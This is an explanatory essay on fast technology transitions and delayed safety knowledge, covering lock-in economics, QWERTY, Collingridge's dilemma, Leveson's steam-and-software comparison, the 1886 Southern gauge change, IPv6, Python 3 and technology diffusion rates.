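# Fast technology transitions and late safety knowledge: what past infrastructure and software switches show

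## What is the pattern, and how could one tell whether a case fits it?

A technology transition happens when a whole population of users moves from one way of doing something to another, such as from sail to steam on rivers, from propellers to jets in the air, or from one network protocol to its successor. Economists have studied what makes users stay or leave, and safety engineers have studied what goes wrong afterwards. A popular generalisation covering both subjects holds that new technologies replace old ones quickly, unevenly and before anyone understands the dangers.

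That sentence makes three claims, and any of them can be false while the others are true. For example, a slow change can still happen before people understand its hazards, and a fast one can turn out to be harmless.

Whether a change was quick depends on where the count starts and what one counts. The historian Edgerton (2008) points out that steam power, which most people associate with the early industrial revolution, mattered more in 1900 than in 1800, in both relative and absolute terms. The change was slow if counted from the invention of the engine, though the switch to steam on a single river may have been fast. The size of what is being replaced also matters. In *The Automobile Road to Technological Change*, Nakicenovic (1986) found that new technologies replaced old ones inside motor vehicles considerably faster than whole transport systems changed. It is reasonable to call a change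 quick if half the users switch before their old machines would have worn out.

A transition is uneven when some groups or places move well before others that could have moved at the same time. A change that reached both large and small firms, or both rich and poor countries, within the same few years would count against this part of the claim.

The remaining part of the pattern is that use came before understanding. Testing this requires dates and some idea of why a population of users switches or stays put.

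### Four terms for what holds users in place

A switching cost is what a user must spend, relearn or give up to move from one system to another. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) gives the examples of closing a bank account and opening one elsewhere, learning a new software package, and being drawn to stay with an airline by its frequent-flyer scheme.

A network effect occurs when a system becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A telephone, for example, is more useful to its owner when more people have one. The effect can also be indirect. When more people own one kind of computer, developers write more programs for it, which helps every owner even if they never contact one another.

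The installed base is the users, equipment and skills already committed to a system. For one make of printer, it includes all the printers in homes and offices and the people who know how to clear their paper jams.

Lock-in occurs when switching costs and network effects keep users on a system although a better one exists. For example, a group of friends may all dislike the messaging app they share, but each stays because leaving alone would mean losing touch with the others. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) describes how these forces can tie individual customers or an entire market to early choices. Economists often use the word more loosely, for any buyer who cannot easily leave.

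All four terms matter for safety as well as speed, because a safer design is itself a new system. Whatever keeps users on an old product also keeps them on a dangerous one after someone has built a safer one.

### Six dates

For any case, six dates settle most of the argument:

1. First use, outside trials.
2. Use by half the relevant users, meaning those who could have adopted the technology.
3. First serious harm.
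4. Accepted explanation of the cause. The first person to get it right may be decades ahead of this date.
5. Available remedy.
6. Remedy in general use.

The safety lag is the delay between wide use of a technology and the understanding or control of its hazards. It starts when half the users have switched and ends either when specialists agree on the cause of the hazard or when a remedy is in general use. Anyone who quotes a lag should say which endpoint they used. A case does not fit the pattern if specialists had agreed on the cause before half the users switched.

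The dates need not follow the order of the list. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 volume of case studies, describes how John Snow, a London physician, traced a cholera outbreak to a water pump in Broad Street in 1854. The authorities removed the pump's handle the day after he recommended it. The General Board of Health nevertheless rejected his theory that dirty water carried the disease, and it took another thirty years for Robert Koch to announce that he had found the microbe. The remedy could come before the explanation because Snow knew what the hazard was, even though he didn't understand how it worked.

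According to a later European Environment Agency volume, many American experts warned at a 1925 hearing that lead in petrol would damage health, and an equally effective alcohol additive already existed. Refiners passed over that alternative, and leaded fuel made up 90 percent of American petrol between 1930 and 1976, according to Kovarik's *ETHYL* (2005). In Europe, a 1998 treaty began a phase-out that lasted until 2005.

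Some dates also apply only to a particular place. The United States banned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that damage the ozone layer, from aerosol cans in 1977, several years before most of Europe did. Other cases have no date. For example, asbestos went into so many products that "half the relevant users" has no clear meaning.

### Counting the lag in years or in use

Suppose engineers take thirty years to explain why a certain machine fails, while a thousand of the machines each run for two hundred hours a year. The machines will have run for six million hours before anyone understands the fault. Suppose also that an online service has a hundred million users, who each spend an hour a day on it, and that its makers find and explain a serious fault within thirty days. By then people will have used the service for three billion hours. The delay in explaining the service's fault is 365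 times shorter than the machine's in calendar time, but five hundred times longer in hours of use. These figures are invented, but the same calculation can be applied to other cases.

Safety knowledge can arrive in fewer years than it used to and still come after as much exposure as before, or more. Envirotech Online's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* summarizes a similar point from the agency's second volume, that worldwide adoption of modern technologies spreads any risk further and faster, and outpaces society's ability to understand it.

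Which measure is more informative depends on the hazard. If a fault appears once in a million flights, a larger fleet will reveal it sooner. With asbestos, decades pass between breathing the dust and falling ill, so wider use does not bring the evidence forward. Use during that time adds to the damage. The European Environment Agency cites a 1999 estimate that past exposure would cause another 250,000 to 400,000 asbestos cancers in western Europe over the following thirty-five years.

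### Three things that "not understood" can mean

Sometimes nobody knew about the harm at the time. The European Environment Agency counts the effect of CFCs on the ozone layer as a true surprise before 1974, though it also allows that scientists may have missed important clues earlier.

Sometimes a few people knew about a danger and nobody with power listened. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust injured the workers who breathed it, and that its particles looked jagged like glass under a microscope. A hundred years later, the British government decided to ban white asbestos.

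Sometimes the hazard was common knowledge, and people judged the benefits to be worth it. This was the case with coal, where the dispute was over cost. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, cites an estimate that pollution from coal-fired power stations killed 13,200 Americans in 2010, down from 23,600 in 2004 after tighter controls.

The distinction matters because more research helps only where knowledge is missing. More research would have done little for Deane, who needed a regulator willing to act on what she had found.

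A technology can be in more than one of these situations at once. The European Environment Agency counts mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, as an unknown danger until 1959, six decades after Deane described injuries from asbestos dust. Ignorance can also result from not listening. The agency found that for several decades after leaded petrol was introduced, almost all research on it came from the industry or from scientists it paid.

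Hindsight makes it too easy to put a case under "some knew", because for nearly any technology, somebody once warned of something. The European Environment Agency tried to guard against this by asking its case-study authors for the first *credible scientific* warning and for judgements in the spirit of the times. That helps, but hindsight also makes it easier to see which warnings were credible.

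### Collingridge's dilemma

The best-known theory of why safety knowledge comes late is from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that early in a technology's life, people can still change it but don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

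Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that a harm can be avoided only if someone knows that the technology has or will have the harmful effect and someone is able to alter the technology. Collingridge's example is the motor car. In 1908 engineers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in the fuel or the effects on social life. Today those effects are well known, but the car is very hard to change. As technologies spread, they come to depend on one another, so changing one requires changing many others.

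Collingridge called this entrenchment, and Genus and Stirling relate it to lock-in. It offers a mechanism for the pattern, because the same spread that reveals a hazard also builds the installed base that makes the hazard harder to fix. The idea is still used in policy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) warns that early decisions about how to design and govern AI can set its path for a long time, and uses the history of the internet as evidence.

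Collingridge advised choosing technologies that are easy to correct, meaning that people can find mistakes quickly and undo them cheaply. Croy objects that making a technology easy to correct costs money, and that the ignorance Collingridge assumes would prevent anyone from working out how much to spend. No one in 1908, for example, could have priced a system for monitoring exhaust fumes. Croy also argues that knowledge comes by degrees, so people are never completely ignorant at one point and fully informed later. Forecasters in 1990 could say far more about the consequences of electric cars than anyone in 1908 could say about those of petrol cars.

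A broader objection comes from the record of the past forty years or so. *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that a new technology often brings an old hazard. Smoke and chemical waste have the same chemistry whatever machine produces them, so regulators can know what to expect from a new machine. Rules still lag because the makers resist them, but in many such cases they catch up. Civil aviation and nuclear power are harder to analyse, and Collingridge considered nuclear power the clearest example of his dilemma. The article still counts both as successes, because engineers built in several layers of protection and a fairly small number of competent organisations run the equipment. It adds an important caveat that lagging and then catching up is tolerable only if nothing irreversible happens in between.

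The dilemma looks more like a tendency than a law. For each case, one can ask whether the failure mode (the particular way the system goes wrong) was new, or whether only the machine was new.

### Leveson's comparison of boilers and software

The other source of the idea is an engineering conference paper by Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who studies accidents. *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* (Leveson, 1992; reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter*, 2021) compares the two industries. James Watt refused to build high-pressure steam engines because he expected them to explode. After his patent ran out in 1800, other engineers built them, and they exploded. Leveson argues that the engines improved quickly while the science of boilers lagged behind, so the inventors of safety devices were guarding against causes they did not understand.

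Leveson compares computer hardware to the engine and software engineering to the boiler. Hardware had advanced quickly, but few researchers were studying why programmers make the errors they do. Safety methods therefore rested on assumptions that nobody had properly checked. One was N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the computer takes the majority answer. Engineers had borrowed it from hardware, where duplicate parts protect against random breakdowns. Software faults are design mistakes, and the method works only if the teams' mistakes are independent. She reports that experiments had cast doubt on this independence, while most computerised airliners relied on the method.

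Her most telling case is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. Hardware interlocks were already standard on such machines, so in terms of the six dates, the remedy existed before the Therac-25 did. Its designers left the interlocks out and relied on software to do the same job. By her count, seven accidents with massive overdoses followed between 1985 and 1987 before the company put hardware protection back.

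Leveson did not want to hold computers back. Watt had campaigned against high-pressure steam and Thomas Edison against high-voltage electricity, but both only delayed the technology they feared. She preferred the example of the inventor Elihu Thomson, who also thought high voltage too dangerous but designed safety devices for it and argued that they would give their makers a commercial advantage. For software, she recommended simplicity. Engineers could thoroughly check a Canadian nuclear shutdown system with about 6,000 lines of code, but the methods of the time were inadequate for a British system that had 100,000 lines and mixed control with shutdown.

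The comparison is only suggestive evidence for a general pattern, because it covers two industries and Leveson chose the parallels with a lesson for software engineers in mind. Two facts she reports also complicate the usual account. Watt had predicted the explosions, so the danger of steam was known but had no accepted explanation. She also says that computers had caused few accidents by 1992 because engineers had been slow to let them control dangerous equipment, which would make the software case partly one of restraint.

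### Why a list of disasters proves little

Fast transitions that hurt nobody lead to no inquiries and few books, so anyone who collects cases from memory will collect mostly harmful ones and find the pattern in all of them. To learn how often fast adoption outpaces safety knowledge, one would also need to study the harmless fast transitions, and slow ones for comparison.

The European Environment Agency acknowledges this problem. All its cases are what it calls false negatives, hazards that governments once thought were harmless. Its editors also looked for precautions that proved unnecessary and invited industry representatives to supply examples, but found none they considered sound enough to include. The candidates included the ban on dumping sewage sludge in the North Sea and the alarm over the "millennium bug" in computers. Even if the search had succeeded, the collection would still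 have left out technologies that spread without precautions and caused no harm.

Steamboat boilers, the first jet airliner, internet protocols, Wi-Fi, the methods of AI research and AI agents are also a hand-picked set. The boilers and the airliner are famous because people died, so they can show how a safety lag arises but not how often. Wi-Fi and AI agents were included partly because of their security problems, which is a milder form of the same bias. Internet protocols and research methods were included because many users switched systems, or for years did not, and someone recorded the numbers. The comparison should also include slow transitions and technologies whose makers put safety first. A few of these are enough to refute the claim that the pattern is universal.

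## Why do people keep an inferior system, and how large a gain makes them leave it?

A factory that has already paid for a machine will keep it as long as running it costs less than buying and running a better one. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, calls this the most trivial way in which the past governs the present, because it lasts only until the machine wears out. The economics of lock-in studies systems that persist even after all their original machines have been replaced.

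### The keyboard story

The standard example is the typewriter keyboard whose top row begins with the letters QWERTY. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to Christopher Latham Sholes, who spent six years rearranging an alphabetical keyboard so that the metal typebars would clash less often. Remington took on the machine in 1873 and nearly went bankrupt with it. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters. Rival makers had machines with no typebars to jam, and some used a keyboard whose home row had ten letters that could spell over 70 percent of English words. Even so, between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

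David's explanation is touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and which typists first learned on Remington's layout. Offices bought the machines that trained typists could use, and learners picked the layout that most offices had. Changing the keys on a machine was getting cheaper while retraining typists was getting more expensive, so manufacturers used the layout typists already knew. In the 1930s August Dvorak patented a layout that he said was faster and easier to learn. Hardly anyone switched to it, although David cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

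### How a small lead becomes permanent

David drew on the work of the economist Brian Arthur. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. They use both at first, but once one side happens to have enough more drivers than the other, everyone joins it. Nobody could have predicted which side that would be, and it need not be the better one. A small payment to individual drivers would not make them change.

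His model has two technologies, A and B, and two kinds of adopter who arrive in random order. In the numerical version that Puffert reproduces, half the adopters initially value A at 10 and B at 8, and the other half value A at 8 and B at 10. Every ten adoptions of a technology raise its value to the next adopter by 1. Once A is more than twenty adoptions ahead, even the people who prefer B choose A, so B gets no more adopters.

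Arthur also worked out a case where one technology would be better for everybody, which wasn't true in the previous case. Technology A is worth 10 to the first adopter and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 but gains 3 with every ten. If everyone had chosen B, it would have been worth as much after thirty adoptions as A is after thirty, and after ninety it would have been worth 31 against A's 19. But each new adopter chooses A, because A is worth at least 10 and B, which nobody has adopted, is still worth only 4.

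Arthur's adopters look only at what others have already done, whereas the buyers in Katz and Shapiro's *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985) look ahead. Each buyer will pay the sum of a personal taste for the product and a value that depends on how many users they expect it to have. Several outcomes can then be self-fulfilling. If buyers expect one firm to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it will dominate. Katz and Shapiro also found that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose making their products compatible with others, even where compatibility would leave society better off. The company best placed to ease a change may therefore have the least interest in doing so. Small firms tend to favour compatibility, sometimes even when it costs more than it is worth.

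Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner asked whether such changes come at the right time. Their 1985 paper found that firms with the same preferences and full information would not get stuck on an obsolete standard, but that firms unsure of one another's preferences could. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (1986) looked at changes that have to happen gradually. The first people to adopt the new standard bear more than their share of the temporary incompatibility, which can make a good change come too late, a problem Farrell and Saloner called excess inertia. A change also strands the people who remain on the old standard. The newcomers who cause this do not bear that harm, so a change can also come too early, which they called excess momentum. Excess momentum gets less attention than lock-in but matters just as much for safety.

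### Was QWERTY ever inferior?

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak's layout. They retold the argument for general readers in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996). Much of that article concerns the Navy study, which they eventually found at a pro-Dvorak organisation in Vermont.

Fourteen Navy typists retrained on Dvorak machines and went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 percent. Eighteen others had further training on QWERTY and improved by 28 percent. But the report on the experiment measured the two groups' gains differently. It compared the Dvorak group's first and last tests, while for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, which raised the starting speed and lowered the final one. The higher starting speed alone cut the measured QWERTY gain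 by almost half. Earle Strong, a professor who later tested keyboards for the US government, reported that Dvorak himself, who owned the patent, had run the Navy experiment.

Strong's own experiment, in the 1950s, had the opposite result. Ten government typists needed well over 25 days of Dvorak training, at four hours a day, to regain their old speeds. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of matched skill and improved more slowly than the QWERTY group. Strong concluded that retraining would never pay for itself.

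This is good evidence against the ten-day claim but weaker evidence about the layouts themselves, since experienced QWERTY typists are not a neutral test of what a beginner should learn. Puffert reports that Liebowitz and Margolis cite ergonomic studies giving Dvorak an advantage of at most 2 to 6 percent, while Donald Norman, an authority on ergonomics, puts QWERTY about 10 percent behind. Puffert also notes that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's point about who was teaching touch typing in the 1890s and on which keyboards. In *Separating Myth from Probability*, Kay (2011) used basic probability theory to test some of the reported myths about QWERTY's origins and sided strongly with David.

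David could well be right about why QWERTY won but wrong about how much typists lose by keeping it. Computers let anyone change layout without buying a new machine, so one person can now use Dvorak in an office full of QWERTY users. Few people have switched, apparently because the gain is small and learning the new layout means weeks of slow typing. For most typists, staying with QWERTY is sensible.

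### What remains of the theory

In a later paper, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis argue that an outcome counts as a market failure only if people could have done better with what they knew at the time and at a cost worth paying. A choice that turned out badly for reasons nobody could have foreseen is regrettable, but it was not a mistake at the time. They doubt that avoidable errors last, because anyone who sees one can profit by fixing it. In Arthur's example, the owner of technology B could sell it below cost until it had thirty users, then raise the price.

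Some experimental evidence supports this optimism. According to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan ran a laboratory market in 2009 to see how often people would stay with an inferior product, and found no cases. But switching is easier in a laboratory, where participants have no equipment to scrap and no trade to relearn.

British coal wagons are a harder case for the optimists. The railways kept hauling small, badly braked wagons until after the Second World War. Puffert cites Scott's estimate that modern wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 percent and earned society a return of about 24 percent a year. But collieries and other private owners held many of the wagons, regulations protected those owners, and a railway would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. The old wagons disappeared after the government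 nationalised both the railways and the mines. Whether this case meets Liebowitz and Margolis's standard depends on what it would have cost to change the rules sooner, which Scott did not estimate.

Nuclear power may also have kept an inferior system, in an industry where safety matters more. Cowan (1990) argues in *Nuclear Power Reactors* that although other designs were considered better, light-water reactors came to dominate because the US Navy had developed them early for submarines, which gave them a long lead when a civilian market appeared. The other designs were never developed as much, so their superiority is partly a guess.

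If Liebowitz and Margolis are right about keyboards, the theory of lock-in loses its standard example, but network effects and switching costs still keep people on the systems they have. That people stay does not prove they would be better off leaving, so anyone who claims that a population is locked in to a bad system has to show how much better the alternative is.

### A simple model of the threshold

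How much better does it have to be? Suppose that a system is worth *a* to each user for what it does, plus *b* times the share of all users who are on it. Moving to a new system costs a user *c*. If a share *x* has already moved, a user who is deciding compares:

- staying: *a*(old) + *b*(1 − *x*)
- moving: *a*(new) + *bx* − *c*

The difference between the two values of *a* is the capability gain, the improvement in what users can do, or in its cost, that the new system offers. Subtracting one line from the other shows that a user moves when

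**gain > *c* + *b*(1 − 2*x*)**

At the start, *x* is zero and the gain has to cover the user's own moving cost and the whole value of the network left behind. When half the users have moved, the two networks are worth the same and only the moving cost counts. After that, the network pulls people towards the new system. (Katz and Shapiro let each extra user matter less as a network grows. A straight line is easier to follow and gives the same general picture.)

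If *b* = 10 and moving costs are spread evenly among users from 0 to 8, a gain of 10 moves nobody, because even a user with no moving cost would only break even. A gain of 11 moves the users whose cost is below 1, who are 12.5 percent of the total. Once they have moved, anyone whose cost is below 3.5 benefits from moving, and the share who have moved rises to about 44 percent. At that point anyone whose cost is below 9.75 benefits, so everyone moves.

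So a slightly larger gain makes everyone switch instead of no one. People can also refuse a system that would make all of them better off. If they all moved together for a gain of 10, each would keep the full value of the network and pay at most 8, so everyone would end up at least 2 ahead. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* describes staying as an inefficient Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody does better by moving alone, even though everyone would do better by moving together.

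For smaller gains, somebody has to induce users to switch until the share on the new system reaches a tipping point, after which the rest follow without further inducement. If the users with the lowest costs switch first, the tipping point in this example is (10 − gain) ÷ 12, which is a quarter of the users for a gain of 7 and half for a gain of 4.

People with low *c* switch first. They have little equipment to write off and few habits to unlearn, but nothing in the model suggests that they are better than others at spotting danger. The inequality has no term for a hazard that nobody knows about, so such a hazard cannot slow the change, however bad it is.

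If the hazard is discovered after everyone has moved, nobody would switch to a safer design, even one worth 9 more to every user. The real situation may be worse, because users count only their own benefits, and so ignore much of the value of a safer machine when the harm falls on passengers or neighbours.

### What lowers the threshold

A converter is a device or program that lets users of the old and new systems work together. If it preserves half of the value that users on different systems would otherwise lose, *b* in the inequality falls from 10 to 5. A gain of 6 is then enough to start and complete the change, although this takes five rounds of moving, compared with three for the gain of 11. A perfect converter removes the network term, so each user compares only the gain with *c*.

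A good converter makes a change easier to start but can also leave it unfinished. With a perfect converter and a gain of 4, the half of the users whose switching costs are below 4 move. The other half never do, because they can still work with everyone who moved and so lose nothing by staying behind.

An agreed date works by changing what users expect. If every user believes that all the others will move on a certain day, each one chooses between joining them and being left alone, so the condition for moving becomes gain > *c* − 10. Nobody's cost is above 8, so everybody moves, even for no gain. This means an agreed date can also move people into a bad system. The average moving cost is 4, so any agreed change that brings a gain of less than 4 leaves the users worse off as a group.

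An order to switch can add a penalty for staying. A gain of 7 and a penalty of 4 have the same effect as a gain of 11. The order need not cover everyone. With a gain of 7, a government or a large customer can compel slightly more than a quarter of the users, starting with those who can move most easily, and leave the rest to follow.

### Thirteen thousand miles of track in two days

The railways of the American South used all of these methods in 1886. Their tracks were mostly five feet wide, while nearly all the rest of the country used four feet eight and a half inches. *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019) describes how work crews started early on May 31 and moved one rail three inches inwards along 13,000 miles of line in about 36 hours. Trains were running again by the evening of June 1. Between 1885 and 1887, the share of Southern track that could take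 standard trains rose from 29 to 92 percent.

The railways already had converters for moving cars between tracks of different gauges. Where the gauges met, a steam hoist lifted each car and workers swapped its wheel assembly for one of the other width. This took only minutes per car, but a whole train could wait much longer, and the railways had to keep yards full of spare wheels. Cars on mismatched wheel assemblies ran slowly, damaged the track and could tip over on curves. The total expense rose as trade with the North grew.

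No single railway could do much about it. If a line on the edge of the region changed alone, it would only move the break from one end of its track to the other, and a line in the interior would cut itself off from its neighbours. Two large railways to the Midwest converted early, in 1881 and 1885, which put pressure on their competitors and showed how to do the work.

The others had a cartel, the Southern Railway & Steamship Association, which fixed freight rates and punished members who undercut them. Its railways decided in July 1885 to convert the following year, and committed to the dates in February 1886. In the weeks before the conversion, crews prepared the track and altered part of the rolling stock. Gross estimates that the total cost was at least $1.2 million, about $31 million in today's money. One of the smaller railways spent roughly 1.6 times the direct annual cost of its breaks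 in gauge, so the work would have paid for itself in under two years.

On the shorter routes that Gross studied, the share of freight going all the way by rail rose from 40 to 56 percent, while the steamships' share fell. Total shipments grew no faster on those routes than on the longer, less affected ones, and the cartel did not lower its prices. Gross argues that the cartel helped make the change possible by giving the railways a place to agree and a way to recover the cost, but also kept customers from getting much of the saving. The first claim seems right for the South, but such a change does not necessarily need a cartel, since other American regions had already converted to the standard gauge without this one.

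The new gauge was not technically better, either. Engineers tend to prefer wider track for its speed, stability and carrying capacity. The Southern railways gave up their five-foot gauge because other railways used the narrower one, so almost the whole gain came from the network. The two-day conversion followed about ten months of planning and several decades of putting up with the problem. Spain, which also has its own gauge, has not converted, and Puffert gives an estimated cost of $5 billion as the reason.

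### Two slow changes in software

Internet Protocol version 4 (IPv4) allows about 4.3 billion addresses, too few for the devices people now connect. Engineers published the first specification of its successor, IPv6, in 1995. IPv6 has far more addresses than anyone is likely to need, but three decades later much of the internet still runs on IPv4.

Any one user gains almost nothing from IPv6, because the same web pages appear either way. A device that has only an IPv6 address cannot talk directly to one that has only IPv4, so a network that adopts IPv6 usually has to run both protocols, or pay for translation, until the others have switched. This is an example of Farrell and Saloner's excess inertia. Network address translation also made the shortage of IPv4 addresses bearable by letting all the devices in a home or office share one public address. Like the perfect converter in the model,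 it removed much of the pressure to switch. No one had the power to set a date for the whole internet, as the managers of its much smaller predecessor had done for the change to TCP/IP in 1983.

The programming language Python did eventually get a date for its switch. Its developers released version 3 in December 2008 and deliberately broke compatibility with version 2 to fix old design mistakes, above all in how programs handled text. Many existing programs would not run without changes. For someone with a working program, the improvements were modest and the rewriting was tedious. Programs also relied on libraries, which are packages of code maintained by other people, and owners could not easily move their programs until those libraries had moved. The library maintainers had little reason to hurry while most of their users were still on version 2.

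An automatic tool helped programmers convert Python 2 code to Python 3, though imperfectly. Programmers also learned to write code that ran under both versions, so a library could support Python 3 without dropping its Python 2 users. The developers had planned to stop supporting Python 2 in 2015, but in 2014 they postponed this to 2020 and kept to that date. After that, anyone still using Python 2 no longer received security fixes from the core team, a penalty that grew with time. The change took more than eleven years, even though the new version was free to download.

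### Do AI coding tools make moving cheaper?

People now use AI to rewrite working code so that it does the same thing on a new system. Willison (2024) quotes the programmer Steve Yegge, who says that the choice of a database or user-interface framework used to be nearly permanent, and that large language models are making migrations much easier, cheaper and faster. This is a practitioner's impression, given without figures. A proper test would compare the total time and money spent on similar migrations with and without the tools, including the time people spend reviewing the new code and repairing what it breaks.

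Suppose he is right and the tools halve every user's moving cost, so that *c* in the example runs from 0 to 4. A gain of 10 still moves nobody. A gain of 11 now moves a quarter of the users at once and the rest in the next round, so a change that would have happened anyway happens faster. The gain needed to start it is the same as before, because the first movers already had moving costs near zero and the network held them back. Using AI to write converters might do more, because if that halved *b*, a gain of 6 would start the change.

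On this reasoning, tools that make code easier to rewrite should matter most where one organisation owns all the code and can move it together, since *b* hardly affects the decision. They would have helped with Python, where much of the delay was programmers' labour, and would have helped more if they had updated the shared libraries first. They would do less for IPv6, where a network that has moved must still deal with the ones that have not. *c* also includes checking that the new program behaves like the old one. A team that can translate a million lines in a week still has to do this, and if it skips the check, the move looks like less work than it is.

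## How fast do technologies replace one another, and who changes first?

The threshold model shows whether users will leave an old system, but not how many years this will take. Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, proposed a formula with a time scale and found that it closely matched the records of many different substitutions.

### The S-shaped curve

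Let *f* be the share of a market that the new technology holds in year *t*, and let *m* be the year when it reaches half. The formula is

**f ÷ (1 − f) = e^(r(t − m))**

The left side is the ratio of new to old, which grows each year by a constant factor set by *r*. Plotted over time, *f* forms an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly at first, climbs fastest when old and new each have half the market, and levels off as the last users switch. Fisher and Pry summarised each case by its takeover time, the years a technology needs to go from 10 to 90 percent of the market, which is about 4.4 ÷ *r*.

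Peterka (1977), in *Macrodynamics of Technological Change*, reprints their list of seventeen substitutions. In one, steelmakers replaced open-hearth furnaces, which took hours to refine a batch, with much faster furnaces that blow oxygen into the molten iron. The takeover time was 10.5 years and the midpoint was 1968, so *r* was about 0.42 and the ratio of oxygen-furnace steel to open-hearth steel grew by roughly half each year. For 1965 the formula gives a ratio of 0.28, or 22 percent of the market for the new furnaces. It gives them 1 percent in 1957, 10 percent near the end of 1962 and 90 percent in 1973. Someone who first noticed them at 10 percent might well have called the change sudden, having missed nearly six years of steady growth.

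Other substitutions on the list were much slower. The open hearth had needed 42 years to take over from the older Bessemer process, and synthetic rubber needed 58 years to take over from natural rubber. Rubber also fits the curve least well, because so much effort went into synthetic rubber during the Second World War.

The fit is close partly because of which cases Fisher and Pry could include. A technology that never catches on, such as Dvorak's keyboard, leaves no curve to fit. Their list also includes plastic replacing metal in cars, which they projected would be half complete in 1981, ten years after they published, but cars are still mostly metal. The formula describes the pace of a substitution that runs to completion, and an early rise in a new technology's share is weak evidence that it will fully replace the old one.

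### Which farms and firms moved first

Zvi Griliches studied how unevenly American farmers adopted hybrid maize between 1933 and 1956, and Stokey (2020) summarizes his results in *Technology Diffusion*. Hybrids covered a tenth of the maize acreage in parts of Iowa and Illinois by 1935. Oklahoma reached that level in 1945 and parts of Alabama in 1949.

Farmers in Alabama adopted hybrid corn later partly because suitable seed reached them later. Breeders had to develop a separate variety for each locality, and seed companies went first to the places where they could sell the most. Farmers also had more to gain in some places than in others, because people believed that hybrids raised yields by about 20 percent, which is worth more on an acre that already yields a lot. Griliches found that farmers switched faster, and in the end more completely, where hybrids were more profitable.

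Edwin Mansfield did similar work on twelve innovations in coal mining, steel, brewing and railways. On average, half of the firms had adopted an innovation after 7.8 years, but the time ranged from under one year to fifteen. Firms moved faster when the new equipment was more profitable and when it cost less relative to their assets. Mansfield also checked whether firms held back when they had durable old equipment to write off. Adoption was slower in those cases, but the effect was too weak to tell from chance, and twelve cases provide little evidence either way. He counted only larger firms, and all of them eventually adopted every innovation, so 7.8 years is probably too short for industry in general.

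The speed of adoption sometimes depends on conditions outside the technology, such as wages. Tractors went on sale in the United States in 1910, and their quality-adjusted price fell most steeply before 1920, yet few farmers bought one in that decade. Adoption took until about 1960. Stokey reports Manuelli and Seshadri's explanation that farm wages stayed flat until the mid-1930s and then rose sharply, which made a labour-saving machine worth buying.

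### How long countries wait

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies and 166 countries. It estimates that, on average, a technology reached a country 45 years after its invention.

Few countries recorded when they first used a technology, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the year from the shape of later use. Use tends to rise steeply soon after a technology arrives, then flatten. If a country's curve is still steep when others have flattened, the country probably started late. In the 2008 draft of their paper, the lag between invention and adoption averaged 47 years, with a median of 35. For steam and motor ships, they date adoption to 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The first American steamboat was patented in 1788, so even the United States had a lag of 25 years.

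Comin and Hobijn discarded about a third of the method's estimates in the draft because they were too imprecise to use or implied that a country had adopted a technology more than ten years before it was invented. The lag measures only the wait before a technology arrives in a country and excludes the time that users there then take to switch.

Newer technologies arrived sooner. The lag between invention and arrival was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented, and this trend began long before the digital era. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than fifteen years. Some of the trend may come from the records, since data that stop in 2003 cannot include a fifty-year lag for a technology invented in 1983. But this can hardly explain all of the trend, because most of the world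 had the internet by 2003.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the data to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. The average was 119 years for ships, 39 for cars, 14 for personal computers and 6 for the internet. But some recent inventions still have long lags. Solar power has a lag of 56 years, counted from the silicon cell that Bell Labs made in 1954, and electric cars have a lag of 37, counted from a prototype that General Motors showed in 1973. Electric cars were already common around 1900, so the 37 years measure only how long they took to return. Both technologies existed for decades before they were cheap enough for most buyers.

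Countries also differ in how much they use a technology after it arrives. Developing economies use the technologies that have reached them about 53 percent as intensively as rich ones do. Fink and colleagues found that this gap widened for technologies invented before 1990 and narrowed for later ones. However, the later ones are three generations of mobile network, and their use was measured by counting the people who live within range of a signal, many of whom may not own a phone that can use it. The narrowing could be real, but these figures cannot show that people in poorer countries use the networks as much as people in rich ones.

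### Jumps in performance and jumps in use

Smooth curves might hide the most important changes if technologies sometimes advance in sudden leaps. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for such leaps in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). The investigation covers 38 trends, including the height of buildings, the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the strength of explosives.

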